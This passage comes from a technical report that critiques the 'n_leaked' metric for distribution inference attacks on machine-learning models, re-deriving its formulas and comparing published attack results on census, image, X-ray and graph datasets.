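For ratios of 50% and 20%, the fractions are 0.4 and 0.625, so *r* is 0.625. Counting men instead of women changes the ratios to 50% and 80% but leaves *r* unchanged, as it should.

**Solving for *n*.** Set the ceiling equal to the accuracy ω that the attack achieved. Then $(2\omega-1)^2 = 1-r^n$, so $r^n = 1-(2\omega-1)^2 = 4\omega(1-\omega)$, and taking logarithms gives

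$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log\left(\max\left(\dfrac{\min\alpha}{\max\alpha},\ \dfrac{1-\max\alpha}{1-\min\alpha}\right)\right)}.$$

The numerator depends only on how well the attack did, and the denominator depends only on how far apart the candidates are. Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive, and any base works as long as both use the same one. An attack that guesses at random has $4\omega(1-\omega)=1$ and scores 0.

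The choice of inequality in the last stage affects the range of values the measure can take. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same chain, but with Pinsker's inequality, to find how many human comparisons it takes to learn which of two options is better. Pinsker's inequality would give $n = 2(2\omega-1)^2/\log(1/r)$ here, which for the hospital could not exceed 4.3, even for a perfect attack. Canonne also discusses a weaker version of Bretagnolle–Huber, stated in Tsybakov's textbook, in which δ is at most $1-\tfrac12 e^{-D_{KL}}$. That version would give a negative number of records for any attack below 75% accuracy.

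### What the numbers look like

Suri and Evans illustrate the formula with attacks that are right 95% of the time, for which the numerator is log 0.19 = −1.66. For 0.5 against 1.0, *r* is 0.5 and n_leaked is 1.66/0.693 = 2.4, which they give as "≈ 3", presumably rounding up to a whole record. For 0.5 against 0.52, *r* is 0.5/0.52 = 0.962 and n_leaked is about 42. A year later, *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (Suri, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gave two more examples at the same accuracy, 0.5 against 0.9 and 0.5 against 0.51.

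| Candidate ratios | *r* | n_leaked at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.500 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.556 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.625 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.52 | 0.962 | 42 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.980 | 84 |

An accuracy of 65% is worth 0.71 records when the candidates are 0.2 and 0.3, and only 0.06 when they are 0.2 and 0.9.

With the hospital's ratios held fixed, n_leaked rises faster as accuracy approaches 100%. An attack that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 records, one at 99% gets 6.9, and one at 99.9% gets 11.8. At 100% the numerator is the logarithm of zero, so n_leaked is infinite. An attack tested on a thousand models would therefore score 11.8 if it made one mistake and infinity if it made none, so the score can depend heavily on the result for a single model.

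The infinite value arises only because testing is limited. In the game, a classifier trained on 3,200 records can't reveal more than those records do, so an attack's true accuracy stays below the ceiling for *n* = 3,200, and its true n_leaked can't exceed 3,200. Very large values mostly mean that the experiment included too few models to show the attack's rare errors.

Suri and Evans describe an attack's n_leaked as "equivalent" to drawing that many records and running an optimal test. The later wording of Suri and colleagues, the *minimum* number of records an attacker would need, is closer to what the derivation establishes. Every inequality in the chain overstates what the imagined attacker can achieve with *n* records, so it may really need more than n_leaked of them. (One record from the hospital gives exactly 65% accuracy, as calculated earlier, but the formula assigns an attack at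 65% only 0.2 records.)

### Estimating the ratio itself

Suri and Evans give a separate formula, based on squared error, for attacks that estimate the share of women as a number, because accuracy is not a suitable measure for such estimates.

The imagined attacker again receives *n* records, of which *k* turn out to be women's. Suri and Evans assume that it considered every share between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability density it should assign to a share *z* after seeing the records is proportional to

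$$z^k(1-z)^{n-k},$$

which has its peak at $z = k/n$. So the attacker simply reports the proportion of women in its sample.

To find its error, count each record as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If the true share is α, one such number has mean α and variance α(1−α). The sample proportion is the average of *n* of them, so its mean is also α and its variance is *n* times smaller. Since it is right on average, its expected squared error equals its variance:

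$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{k}{n}-\alpha\Big)^2\right] = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}.$$

Setting this equal to the squared error of the attack on the model and solving for *n* gives

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\text{squared error}}.$$

(Suri and Evans write ω for the squared error too, so the symbol has opposite meanings in their two theorems: a high ω is good for the attacker in one and bad in the other.)

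An attack that is always off by five percentage points has a squared error of 0.0025. If the true share of women is 50%, the attack is worth 0.25/0.0025 = 100 leaked records. At a true share of 20% it is worth 64, and at 5% only 19. The same error is worth fewer records near the extremes because a small sample gives a more precise estimate there. If the patients are all women or all men, one leaked record gives the exact share, and the formula returns zero for any attack with a nonzero error. Suri and Evans exclude shares of 0 and 1 when they average the measure.

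This derivation uses no inequalities, so the count is exact for an attacker that reports the sample proportion. The two-ratio count is a lower bound, and numbers from the two formulas aren't directly comparable even though they share a name and a unit.

If every share is equally likely beforehand, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which pulls the sample proportion slightly towards one half. Its average squared error is $1/(6(n+2))$, against $1/(6n)$ for the sample proportion, so it needs two fewer records to reach the same error. With a hundred records, the difference is negligible. With no records, the estimate is 1/2, and its average squared error is 1/12, the blind-guessing baseline calculated earlier, which the sample proportion needs two records to match.

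An attacker that ignores the classifier and always answers "50%" can therefore be credited with leaked records. If 40% of the patients are women, this blind guess has a squared error of 0.01, and the formula gives 24 leaked records. If exactly half are women, it gives infinitely many. Hartmann and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the error of the best blind guess. Suri and Evans's formula has no such correction, so a high n_leaked for an estimate is evidence of leakage only if the attack also clearly beats a constant guess over a range of true shares.

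### Graphs

Some models are trained on networks, such as papers linked by citations. An attacker may want to know the training network's average degree, which is the average number of links per node. The formula for two ratios doesn't apply here because a node's degree is a whole number, not a yes-or-no attribute.

Suri and Evans handle this by treating a graph as a sample of degrees. They reason that an attacker interested only in degrees can ignore everything else about the nodes. One leaked record is now the degree of one node. They also assume that the degrees follow Zipf's law, under which high values become rarer according to a power of the value. Under candidate *b*, the probability that a node has degree *x* is

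$$\rho_b(x) = \frac{x^{-s_b}}{H_{N_b,s_b}}, \qquad x = 1,\dots,N_b, \qquad H_{N,s} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} k^{-s}.$$

Here $N_b$ is the highest possible degree, $s_b$ sets how steeply the probabilities fall, and the generalized harmonic number $H_{N_b,s_b}$ makes them add up to 1. The mean degree is $H_{N_b,s_b-1}/H_{N_b,s_b}$.

Label the candidates so that $N_0 \le N_1$. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{\rho_0(x)}{\rho_1(x)} = \frac{H_{N_1,s_1}}{H_{N_0,s_0}}\;x^{\,s_1-s_0}.$$

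If $s_1 > s_0$, this is largest at the highest degree, $x = N_0$. Otherwise it is largest at $x = 1$, where the power of *x* equals 1. As before, the logarithm of the largest value is an upper bound on the divergence, and the remaining steps are unchanged:

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{-\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log\dfrac{H_{N_1,s_1}}{H_{N_0,s_0}} + \max(s_1-s_0,\,0)\,\log N_0}.$$

This time there is generally only one usable bound. If $N_1$ is larger than $N_0$, candidate 1 allows degrees that are impossible under candidate 0, so the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite.

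Suppose two graphs have mean degrees of 13 and 14. With both exponents equal to 1, maximum degrees of 61 and 67 produce these means almost exactly, and an attack that is right 95% of the time has an n_leaked of about 85 nodes. But two parameters determine each mean, so other choices fit equally well. If the maximum is 67 in both graphs and the exponents are about 1.05 and 1, the means are again 13 and 14, but the same attack has an n_leaked of about 18 nodes. An n_leaked for graphs is therefore hard to interpret without the fitted maximum degree *N* and exponent *s*.

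The assumptions are also stronger than for ratios. The argument assumes that degrees are independent, but in a real graph every link adds to the degree of two nodes. Suri and Evans varied the mean degree of their citation network by removing nodes of high or low degree. Removing low-degree nodes takes out the values that are most common under Zipf's law, so the altered graphs may fit the law poorly. They give no count for attacks that estimate the mean degree as a number, although the argument about sample proportions would carry over and give a count equal to the variance of the degrees divided by the attack's squared error.

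Suri and Evans say they have no way to compute n_leaked for their other graph property, the average clustering coefficient. A node's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. They attacked a model that detects botnets (networks of hijacked computers), trying to tell whether it had trained on graphs with an average coefficient below 0.0061 or above 0.0071.

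The derivation needs a probability for each possible leaked record under each candidate, but it isn't clear what a record would be. A single node carries no information about clustering unless its neighbourhood is included, and the neighbourhoods of nearby nodes overlap, so their divergences wouldn't simply add up. If a record is a whole graph, one record is enough to tell the candidates apart, because the two ranges don't overlap. A range of coefficients also doesn't specify a distribution, whereas a ratio of women combined with *D* does. Many different populations of graphs have an average coefficient below 0.0061, and the likelihood ratio would depend on which of them was used as the candidate.

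## How close is that number to what real leaked records would give?

The two-ratio formula inverts an upper bound on accuracy, so n_leaked is only a lower bound on the number of real records an attacker would need. The number of women in a batch of records follows a binomial distribution, which we can use to calculate the true number and see how far n_leaked falls below it. The exact figures below were calculated this way for this report and are not published results, so the working is included.

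The easiest case is telling a dataset with 50% women from one with 100%. The best test is to guess 50% if any record is a man's and 100% otherwise. It is wrong only when the true ratio is 50% but all *n* records are women's, which happens with probability $1/2^n$ at that ratio. If the two ratios are equally likely, the test's accuracy is therefore $1 - 1/2^{n+1}$, or 93.75% for three records and 96.9% for four. An attack that is right 95% of the time has an n_leaked of 2.4 but an *exact sample equivalent* of four, the smallest number of records with which the best test is at least 95% accurate.

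Telling 0.5 from 0.9 with the same accuracy takes twelve records. The best test is to choose 90% if at least nine of the twelve records are women's. When the truth is 50%, nine or more are women's 7.3% of the time, and when it is 90%, eight or fewer are women's 2.6% of the time, so the average error is 4.9%. Eleven records give an accuracy of only 93.9%. For this pair, n_leaked is 2.8.

When the ratios are close, the batches are large enough for a normal approximation. For 0.5 against 0.52, the proportion of women in a batch has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt n$ under either candidate, and the test's threshold is halfway between them, 0.01 from each. The test is right 95% of the time when 0.01 equals 1.645 standard deviations, which requires about 6,800 records. The formula gives 42, but an attacker with 42 leaked records would be right only about 55% of the time.

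If a thief took the complete training set of one of Suri and Evans's census models, they would have 3,200 records, drawn at random as in the game. Using the best test, they would tell 50% from 52% with 87% accuracy. The formula would convert that accuracy to about 20 leaked records instead of 3,200.

### Where the records go missing

Most of the loss comes from the step in the proof that replaces the average log-likelihood ratio with its maximum. With 50% and 52% as the candidates, a woman's record adds log(0.52/0.5) = 0.0392 to the evidence for 52%. A man's record subtracts log(0.5/0.48) = 0.0408. If 52% is the truth, the average record contributes

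$$0.52\times 0.0392 - 0.48\times 0.0408 \approx 0.0008,$$

because the women's and men's records almost cancel. The formula uses 0.0392, as if every record were a woman's. That is 49 times too much evidence per record. Using the true divergence in the rest of the derivation raises the answer from 42 to about 2,075.

The proof gives away another factor of two when it passes from the overlap $\sum\sqrt{PQ}$ to the divergence. That step isn't necessary. The overlap for *n* independent records is just the overlap for one record raised to the power *n*, so one can stop there and solve for *n*:

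$$n = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{2\log\Big(\sqrt{\alpha_0\alpha_1}+\sqrt{(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)}\Big)}.$$

This is as easy to compute as the published formula and is still a lower bound. It gives about 4,150 for 0.5 against 0.52. The remaining gap to 6,800 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step.

| Candidate ratios | n_leaked at 95% accuracy | Using the true divergence | Using the overlap | Exact sample equivalent |
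|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 12 |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 15.8 | 26 |
| 0.5 and 0.52 | 42 | 2,075 | 4,150 | 6,800 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 84 | 8,300 | 16,600 | 27,000 |

In the first row, the maximum takes no work to find, because a population that is all women produces only women's records. In every row, the exact number is between 1.6 and 1.7 times the overlap version, so at this accuracy a reader could apply a small correction to the overlap version and get close to the exact number.

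Nobody appears to have published a correction or a tighter formula. Suri and Evans's 2022 journal version has the same theorems as the preprint, and Suri and colleagues used the two-ratio formula unchanged later that year.

The formula underestimates the number of records an attacker needs by a factor of 1.7 in the first row of the table and about 320 in the last, so multiplying n_leaked by a constant would not correct it. The factor varies because, near 50%, halving the gap between the candidates doubles n_leaked but quadruples the number of records needed.

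This undermines the comparison the measure was meant to allow. An attack that is right 95% of the time when distinguishing 0.5 from 0.9 has an n_leaked of 2.8, while one that is right 60% of the time when distinguishing 0.5 from 0.52 has an n_leaked of 1.0, so the first looks stronger. Their exact sample equivalents are 12 and about 160, which reverses the ranking.

The version for graphs uses the same maximum and has the same problem. In the earlier example, we could fit mean degrees of 13 and 14 in two ways, which gave different values of n_leaked for the same attack. When only the highest possible degree differs, n_leaked is 85 nodes and the exact count is about 120. The maximum is harmless here because the log-likelihood ratio is the same for every degree that both graphs allow. When only the exponent differs, n_leaked falls to 18 nodes, but the exact count rises to well over 2,000 because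 high-degree and low-degree nodes have log-likelihood ratios of opposite sign.

### "One or two samples"

In the experiments of Suri and colleagues, their new attack told census models trained on 50% women from those trained on 20% women with 89.8% accuracy. They give its n_leaked as 2.1. Two real records can be checked by hand:

| Women among two records | Probability if the ratio is 50% | Probability if it is 20% |
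|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The best test picks the larger probability in each row, so with two leaked records its accuracy is (0.64 + 0.50 + 0.25)/2 = 69.5%, about 20 percentage points lower than the attack's. Accuracy rises to 89.4% with fifteen records and 90.7% with sixteen, so the test needs sixteen leaked records to reach the attack's accuracy.

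Both papers nevertheless treat the score as a literal count. Suri and Evans conclude that even their most effective attacks on ratios were less accurate than the best test on two random records, except on the hand X-rays. Suri and colleagues repeat that earlier attacks usually revealed no more than one or two samples would, and infer that most were unlikely to pose a serious privacy risk. The survey *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) also describes n_leaked as the number of records that would leak a comparable amount of information.

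The score is a lower bound, so a score of 2 means that the attacker would have needed at least two records. A claim of "no more than two" would require an upper bound.

Part of the conclusion still holds, because an attack no more accurate than a single record is worth at most one record. A single record's accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the ratios. Suri and Evans report the smallest gap at which their best attacks averaged at least 75% accuracy. That gap was 0.5 for the share of women in the census data and in the celebrity photographs, where a single record also gives 75%. It was 0.6 for race in the census data and age in the photographs, where a single record gives 80%. "About one record" is a fair description for pairs like these. Their white-box attack on ratios of 0.2 and 0.9 in the census data was right 70% of the time, while one record gives 85%.

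They recognised that the X-rays were different. On those, a gap of 0.2 between the two ratios was enough for 75% accuracy. If the ratios were 0.5 and 0.3, an attacker would need eleven leaked records to match that accuracy.

The description also fails for narrower gaps in the census data. On the newer census models, the older white-box attack told 50% from 20% with 78.6% accuracy. Its published n_leaked is 0.8, but matching that accuracy would actually take seven leaked records. Suri and Evans also reran an earlier experiment on 38% against 65% women, where their best attack was right 62.7% of the time. They call this barely better than random guessing and give an n_leaked of about 0.03, although their formula gives 0.12. Guessing from one leaked record would have been right 63.5% of the time, so the attack revealed nearly as much as a single record would.

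At the other extreme, the candidates can be so far apart that the formula stops working. Naidu tests a defence on populations that each consist of one demographic group, so the ratios are 0 and 1, and one leaked record is enough to identify the population with certainty. But both fractions inside the logarithm in the formula's denominator are then zero, so every imperfect attack gets an n_leaked of zero, whether it is right 51% or 99% of the time.

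### Estimates that ignore the model

For attacks that estimate the ratio as a number, the formula is α(1−α) divided by the squared error. It doesn't have this looseness, but an attacker who ignores the model and always answers "50%" still gets credit. If the true share of women is 30%, that answer scores 0.21/0.04 = 5.25 leaked records.

Suri and Evans report scores of 5.1, 6.0, 8.8 and 10.6 for the census data and the celebrity photographs, and summarise most of their regression results as lying between 5 and 10. The constant answer is a useful comparison. Over true ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it scores 0.56, 1.8, 5.25 and 24. At 0.5 its score is infinite, and above that the values repeat in reverse. Its median score is 5.25, slightly better than the weakest of the four attacks. Its mean is infinite, or 7.9 if one leaves out the ratio of 0.5. (Both comparisons are relevant because one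 of their tables labels the scores as means and another labels the same scores as medians.)

So a score between 5 and 10 is not by itself evidence of leakage. The squared errors are better evidence. Over the eleven ratios 0, 0.1, …, 1, the constant answer has an average squared error of 0.1. The attack on race in the census data had an error of 0.091, which Suri and Evans say is not much better than guessing blindly. The other three had errors between 0.030 and 0.053, so those attacks clearly extracted some information from the models. The scores also put two of the attacks in the wrong order. Race in the census data gets 6.0, while age in the photographs gets 5.1 despite its smaller error of 0.047.

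Hartmann and colleagues solve this by subtracting a no-model baseline. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) does something similar for attacks on sensitive attributes. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the attacker's success rate and the success rate of always guessing the most common value. Neither measure is a number of records, but it's possible to subtract the baseline and still measure in records.

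To do so, give the imagined attacker the same starting knowledge as the blind guesser. Before seeing any records it answers 0.5, and as records come in it moves its answer from 0.5 towards the proportion of women in its sample. Let *v* be the average squared error of the blind guess and *s* the average of α(1−α) over the ratios in the experiment. If the attacker moves a fraction *c* of the way, its average squared error is

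$$(1-c)^2\,v + c^2\,\frac{s}{n}.$$

The first term is the error from not moving far enough, and the second is sampling noise. The best choice is $c = v/(v+s/n)$, and the error *e* then satisfies $1/e = n/s + 1/v$. Solving for *n* gives

$$n = s\left(\frac1e - \frac1v\right).$$

The term $s/e$ is the original formula, and $s/v$ is the score it would give a blind guess. Subtracting $s/v$ gives a score of zero to an attack that does no better than a blind guess. With the eleven ratios, $v$ is 0.1 and $s$ is 0.15, so the correction subtracts 1.5 records. For the X-rays, where the ratios ranged only from 0.2 to 0.8, $v$ is 0.04 and $s$ is 0.21, so it subtracts 5.25.

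| Data and property | Squared error of the attack | Published score | Score with the baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 0.091 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Census, sex | 0.053 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Celebrity photographs, age | 0.047 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Celebrity photographs, sex | 0.030 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Hand X-rays, sex | 0.001 | 269.4 | about 200 |

The X-ray result is clearly real, although an error rounded to 0.001 could correspond to between about 135 and 415 records. The other four scores shrink a lot, only partly because of the baseline. The rest of the drop comes from computing one score from the average error instead of averaging separate scores. The attacks tended to give answers near 50%, so their errors were smallest where the true ratio was near 50%, and a few very small errors produce very large scores that raise the average. For sex in the census data, the average error corresponds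 to 2.8 records even before the subtraction, compared with the published 8.8.

These corrected values are also estimates. An attacker who knew that the ratio had to be a multiple of 0.1 would need slightly fewer records than the one imagined here.

### Scores near 100%, and averages

The two-ratio formula gives perfect attacks an infinite n_leaked, so any table that includes them has to handle those values somehow. Suri and colleagues trained 250 target models for each ratio, or 500 for each pair. For the ratios 0.5 and 0.2, one mistake in 500 gives an n_leaked of 10.3. Yet for two attacks on the X-ray data, their table lists an accuracy of 99.9% and an n_leaked of 20.1, where the formula gives 11.8. An n_leaked of 20.1 requires an accuracy of 99.998%, or two mistakes in 100,000, which 500 models are too few to measure.

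Their calculation probably replaced perfect accuracy with 99.998% to keep the result finite. Another of their tables supports this. For an attack on linear models, it reports a mean accuracy of 100.0% and a mean score of 25.9 over ten pairs of ratios. Putting 99.998% into the formula for each pair and averaging the results also gives 25.9. If the substitute had been 99.99%, the two scores would have been 16.6 and 21.5, even with the same attacks and models.

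Getting all 500 answers right supports a lower limit on n_leaked. An attack with a true error rate of 0.6%, which corresponds to an n_leaked of 8, would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 500 attempts. For 0.5 against 0.2, "at least 8" is therefore about the most one can say, and the formula's looseness adds further uncertainty.

Averaging makes this worse because the score rises steeply near perfect accuracy. Suppose two attacks are each tested on two pairs, 0.5 against 0.2 and 0.5 against 0.8, and the formula is the same for both pairs. The first attack is right 80% of the time on both pairs, and its mean score is 0.9 records. The second is right 60% of the time on one pair and 99.9% on the other, which gives it a mean score of 5.9 records even though its mean accuracy is about the same.

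The published averages show something like this. For the share of women in the newer census data, Suri and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 82.5% and a mean n_leaked of 4.2, with a standard deviation of 5.3 across the ten pairs. Perfect results on just the two extreme pairs, 0.5 against 0 and 0.5 against 1, would contribute 2.7 of that 4.2 under the apparent substitution. When they attacked census models trained with privacy-protecting noise, using shadow models trained in the same way, the mean accuracy was higher, at 86.4%, but the mean n_leaked was lower, at 2.9, so the two measures rank the experiments in opposite orders.

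Suri and Evans used medians for their two-ratio results and left out outliers. A median stays finite even if a few scores are infinite. They needed this for their citation network, where scores ranged from about 3 towards infinity, with a median of about 31. But leaving out outliers can remove the most successful attacks, and a median over many pairs still combines scores that are too low by very different factors.

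Comparing attacks on one fixed pair of ratios avoids most of these problems. For a fixed pair, n_leaked always rises with accuracy, so it ranks attacks exactly as accuracy does. It is also roughly proportional to the number of leaked records needed to match an attack's accuracy. On 0.5 against 0.2, an attack that is right 89.8% of the time has an n_leaked of 2.1, and matching it takes 16 records. An attack that is right 95% of the time has an n_leaked of 3.5, and matching it takes 26. The number of records is about seven and a half times n_leaked in both cases, although this factor varies more when only one or two records are involved.

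A fixed pair also allows comparisons between datasets. Equal accuracy on the two datasets means the attacks are equally successful, but not that they are equivalent to the same number of leaked records. An X-ray of a hand only gives clues to the patient's sex, so an attacker holding leaked X-rays would need more of them than the exact counts above suggest.

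## How much have experiments found models to leak on this scale?

Nearly all published values of n_leaked come from two studies led from the University of Virginia. Suri and Evans introduced the measure in 2022 and ran many experiments with it. In early 2023, Suri and colleagues tested a new attack, partly on the same datasets. Most scores in the first study were very low, and the new attack made many of them much higher. The published formula undercounts real records when the attacker is choosing between two ratios, so the attack accuracies used to calculate the scores are often a better guide.

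### Five datasets and a thousand models per distribution

The 2022 study covered tabular data, images and graphs. For each property, Suri and Evans took the best result from three attacks and converted it to a number of leaked records. The score for two candidates is the median over many pairs, excluding outliers.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | What the attacker wants to know | n_leaked, two candidates | n_leaked, direct estimate |
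|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Share of women | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Census | The same | Share of white people | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | Whether the person is smiling | Share of women | 0.3 | 10.6 |
| CelebA | The person's gender | Share of young people | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| RSNA Bone Age (hand X-rays) | Whether the patient is above a certain age | Share of female patients | 6.2 | 269.4 |
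| ogbn-arxiv (citations between computer science papers) | A paper's subject area | Average number of links per paper | 30.6 | none given |
| Chord (computer networks containing botnets) | Which machines belong to the botnet | Average clustering coefficient | none possible | none possible |

They trained 1,000 target models for each candidate distribution and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker and the trainer worked from separate records, as described earlier. Suri and Evans also gave both candidates training sets of the same size, with the same share of each label. (The attacker's sets could still be smaller than the trainer's. For the X-rays the attacker had 1,800 images and the trainer 3,600.)

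To see why the labels matter, suppose 20% of a hospital's male patients and 10% of its female patients come back within a month. A population that is half female then has a return rate of 15%, and one that is 20% female has a rate of 18%. A classifier trained on the second population will predict more returns, and an attack could pick that up without detecting anything else about sex. Keeping the share of returning patients the same in both populations removes this clue.

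### Three ways to attack

The Loss Test is the least demanding of the three attacks, since it needs only the model's predicted labels and no shadow models. As described earlier, the attacker picks the candidate whose test set the model classifies more accurately. This fails when one test set is easier for every model. If men's readmissions are easier to predict, both kinds of hospital classifier will do better on the mostly male test set, so the attacker will answer "20% women" every time and its accuracy will be exactly 50%.

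The Threshold Test accounts for this. The attacker trains 50 shadow models per candidate and finds which of the two test sets better separates the two groups of models. Suppose that on the mostly male set, the models trained on half-female data average 81% accuracy and the others average 84%. The attacker finds the cut-off that best divides the shadow models, perhaps 82.5%, and checks which side the hospital's classifier falls on.

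The third attack is a white-box meta-classifier called a permutation-invariant network, which Ganju and colleagues designed in 2018. It takes the model's parameters as input. Neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the model computes, so two equivalent models can have their parameters in different orders. The meta-classifier therefore processes each neuron's weights separately, using the same function for all neurons in a layer, and adds up the results, which gives the same sum in any order. Suri and Evans extended the method to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and trained it on 800 shadow models per candidate.

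Despite the extra computation, the meta-classifier was not reliably better than the Threshold Test, which beat it in about 30% of the experiments. The two attacks had the same median score, 0.33, on the share of women in the census data with one candidate fixed at 50%. On race in the same data, the meta-classifier found almost no leakage, while the Threshold Test approached 80% accuracy when the other candidate was mostly white. Suri and Evans recommend trying the simple tests before using a meta-classifier. This seems sensible, since an evaluation that used only the "state of the art" meta-classifier would have missed the leak about race.

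### Where the leakage was

The census models leaked mainly when their training population had no women or no men, which the attacks could tell from almost any other population with close to 100% accuracy. Detecting whether a group was present at all was much easier than estimating its share. The CelebA models did not show the same pattern. Suri and Evans suggest that this is because sex is a column in the census data that the model uses directly, whereas a smile detector would have to infer it from the pixels, and may not do so.

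The X-ray models leaked far more. Whenever the two ratios were at least 0.3 apart, the meta-classifier was right at least 90% of the time. The tests that need little computation had median scores of only 0.1 and 0.2 on this dataset, compared with about 6 for the meta-classifier. Most of the useful information was in the first layer of the small network trained on top of a ready-made image model. With 20 shadow models, the meta-classifier averaged 75% accuracy when it used only that layer and 54% when it used every layer. Suri and Evans could not explain why this dataset leaked so much more than the others.

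On the citation graph, the meta-classifier could also estimate the average number of links per paper, with a mean squared error of 0.39. The true averages in the experiments took nine values from 9 to 17. An attacker who always answered 13 would have had a mean squared error of 6.7 over those values, so the meta-classifier's much lower error is strong evidence of leakage. It also did well on averages of 12.5 and 13.5, which it had not seen in training. It is harder to say exactly what it detected than it is for a ratio, because Suri and Evans varied the average by deleting papers with many or few links, which also changes other properties of the graph.

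The direct estimates of ratios are less impressive than they look beside the two-candidate scores, because four of the five are in the range where always answering 50% also scores well. Better evidence comes from Suri and Evans's reuse of the estimating meta-classifiers for the two-candidate problem. They had the meta-classifier estimate the ratio and then chose whichever candidate was closer. The median score rose in all five settings, from 6.2 to 15 for the X-rays and from 0.2 to 0.4 for age in the photographs. This required no further access to the target model, only shadow models trained at more ratios. Apparently, a meta-classifier trained on the whole range learns what changes with the ratio, while one trained on only two ratios may learn some incidental difference between them.

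### From 97% to 62%

Incidental differences affected earlier results too. Ganju and colleagues reported that their meta-classifier could tell census models trained on 38% women from those trained on 65% women with 97% accuracy. Suri and Evans got nearly the same figure with the original experimental design. When they then separated the attacker's data from the trainer's, made the training sets for both candidates the same size and kept the label shares fixed, accuracy dropped to 62%.

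The published formula converts the original result of 97% to 4.0 leaked records and the corrected result of 62% to 0.1. An exact calculation gives about 45 records for the original result and slightly less than one for the corrected result.

Suri and Evans conclude that the attack was detecting other differences between the datasets, not the share of women. They did not measure how much each difference contributed, but each could plausibly have helped the attack.

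When the attacker's data overlaps with the trainer's, the meta-classifier can succeed by recognising training records that the target shares with the shadow models. In the Chord experiments, a meta-classifier trained on ten models was almost always right when attacker and trainer drew on the same pool of graphs, but its accuracy fell to about 51% when they used separate pools. The best attack with separate pools, the simple Loss Test, was 63% accurate.

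The size of the training set is another clue to its makeup. Suppose a dataset has 380 women and 620 men, and someone raises the share of women to 65% by discarding men. Only 205 men remain, so the dataset shrinks from 1,000 records to 585. A model trained on 585 records differs from one trained on 1,000, regardless of the sex of the people in them.

The label shares are less clear-cut. If men earn more than women, a population with more women has fewer high earners, and an attacker who knew this could legitimately use it. In the formal game, the records within each sex keep the same distribution, so the share of high earners should change with the share of women. Holding it fixed makes the test stricter than the definition requires. The 62% may therefore be somewhat lower than a real attacker would achieve, although shared records and unequal sizes would still be artefacts of the experiment.

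The same controls hardly affected another of Ganju and colleagues' tests, which compared census data with no white people against data that was 87% white. Accuracy was 100% in the original test and 99.9% under the stricter design, so the attack does work when the candidates are far enough apart. Hartmann and colleagues instead dealt with overlap by generating synthetic data, which let them draw a fresh training set for every model. When training sets are repeatedly sampled from a finite dataset, the shadow models typically share records.

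### Comparing shadow models in pairs

The Loss Test and the Threshold Test summarise a model's behaviour on a whole test set by its accuracy. The KL Divergence Attack, a black-box attack that Suri and colleagues introduced in the follow-up, instead uses the confidence the model assigns to each possible answer on each record.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on both candidate distributions, normally 50 on each.
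2. It assembles a set of test records, half from each candidate, and runs the target and all the shadow models on them.
3. It takes one shadow model from each candidate and measures how far each one's predictions are from the target's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the test records.
4. The shadow model with the smaller divergence wins the comparison for its candidate. The attacker repeats this over many pairs and combines the results into a single answer.

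Writing $N$ for the shadow model from candidate 0, $P$ for the one from candidate 1 and $M$ for the target, each comparison comes down to

$$\lambda(M,N,P) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(N\,\|\,M)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)\big],$$

and a positive value counts for candidate 1.

For example, the hospital's classifier might give one patient a 30% chance of readmission, while a shadow model trained on 50%-female data gives 32% and one trained on 20%-female data gives 40%. Their divergences from the hospital's classifier are 0.0009 and 0.0226, so the comparison on this patient favours "50% women". All three models predict that the patient won't be readmitted, so an attack based only on accuracy couldn't distinguish them on this patient. Fifty shadow models for each proportion also make 2,500 possible pairs, and Suri and colleagues credit much of the attack's strength to these comparisons.

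They tested it against the Threshold Test, the white-box meta-classifier and an older black-box meta-classifier that works from a model's answers to a fixed set of queries. Besides the earlier datasets, they used Census19, a newer and larger census dataset, and Texas-100X, a collection of patient records from Texas hospitals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the candidate ratios were 0.5 and 0.2. For the citation graph, the candidates were averages of 13 and 10 links.

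| Dataset and property | Threshold Test | Black-box meta-classifier | KL Divergence Attack | White-box meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, women | 50.0 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 78.6 |
| Census19, white people | 53.2 | 52.6 | 92.4 | 74.2 |
| Texas-100X, women | 50.0 | 50.0 | 89.3 | 50.0 |
| Texas-100X, white patients | 50.9 | 50.0 | 86.8 | 50.0 |
| Texas-100X, Hispanic patients | 50.0 | 50.0 | 78.4 | 50.0 |
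| CelebA, women | 54.4 | 57.6 | 89.6 | 57.6 |
| CelebA, young people | 50.3 | 52.6 | 86.4 | 81.0 |
| CelebA, high cheekbones | 50.0 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 95.8 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | 52.0 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 92.0 |
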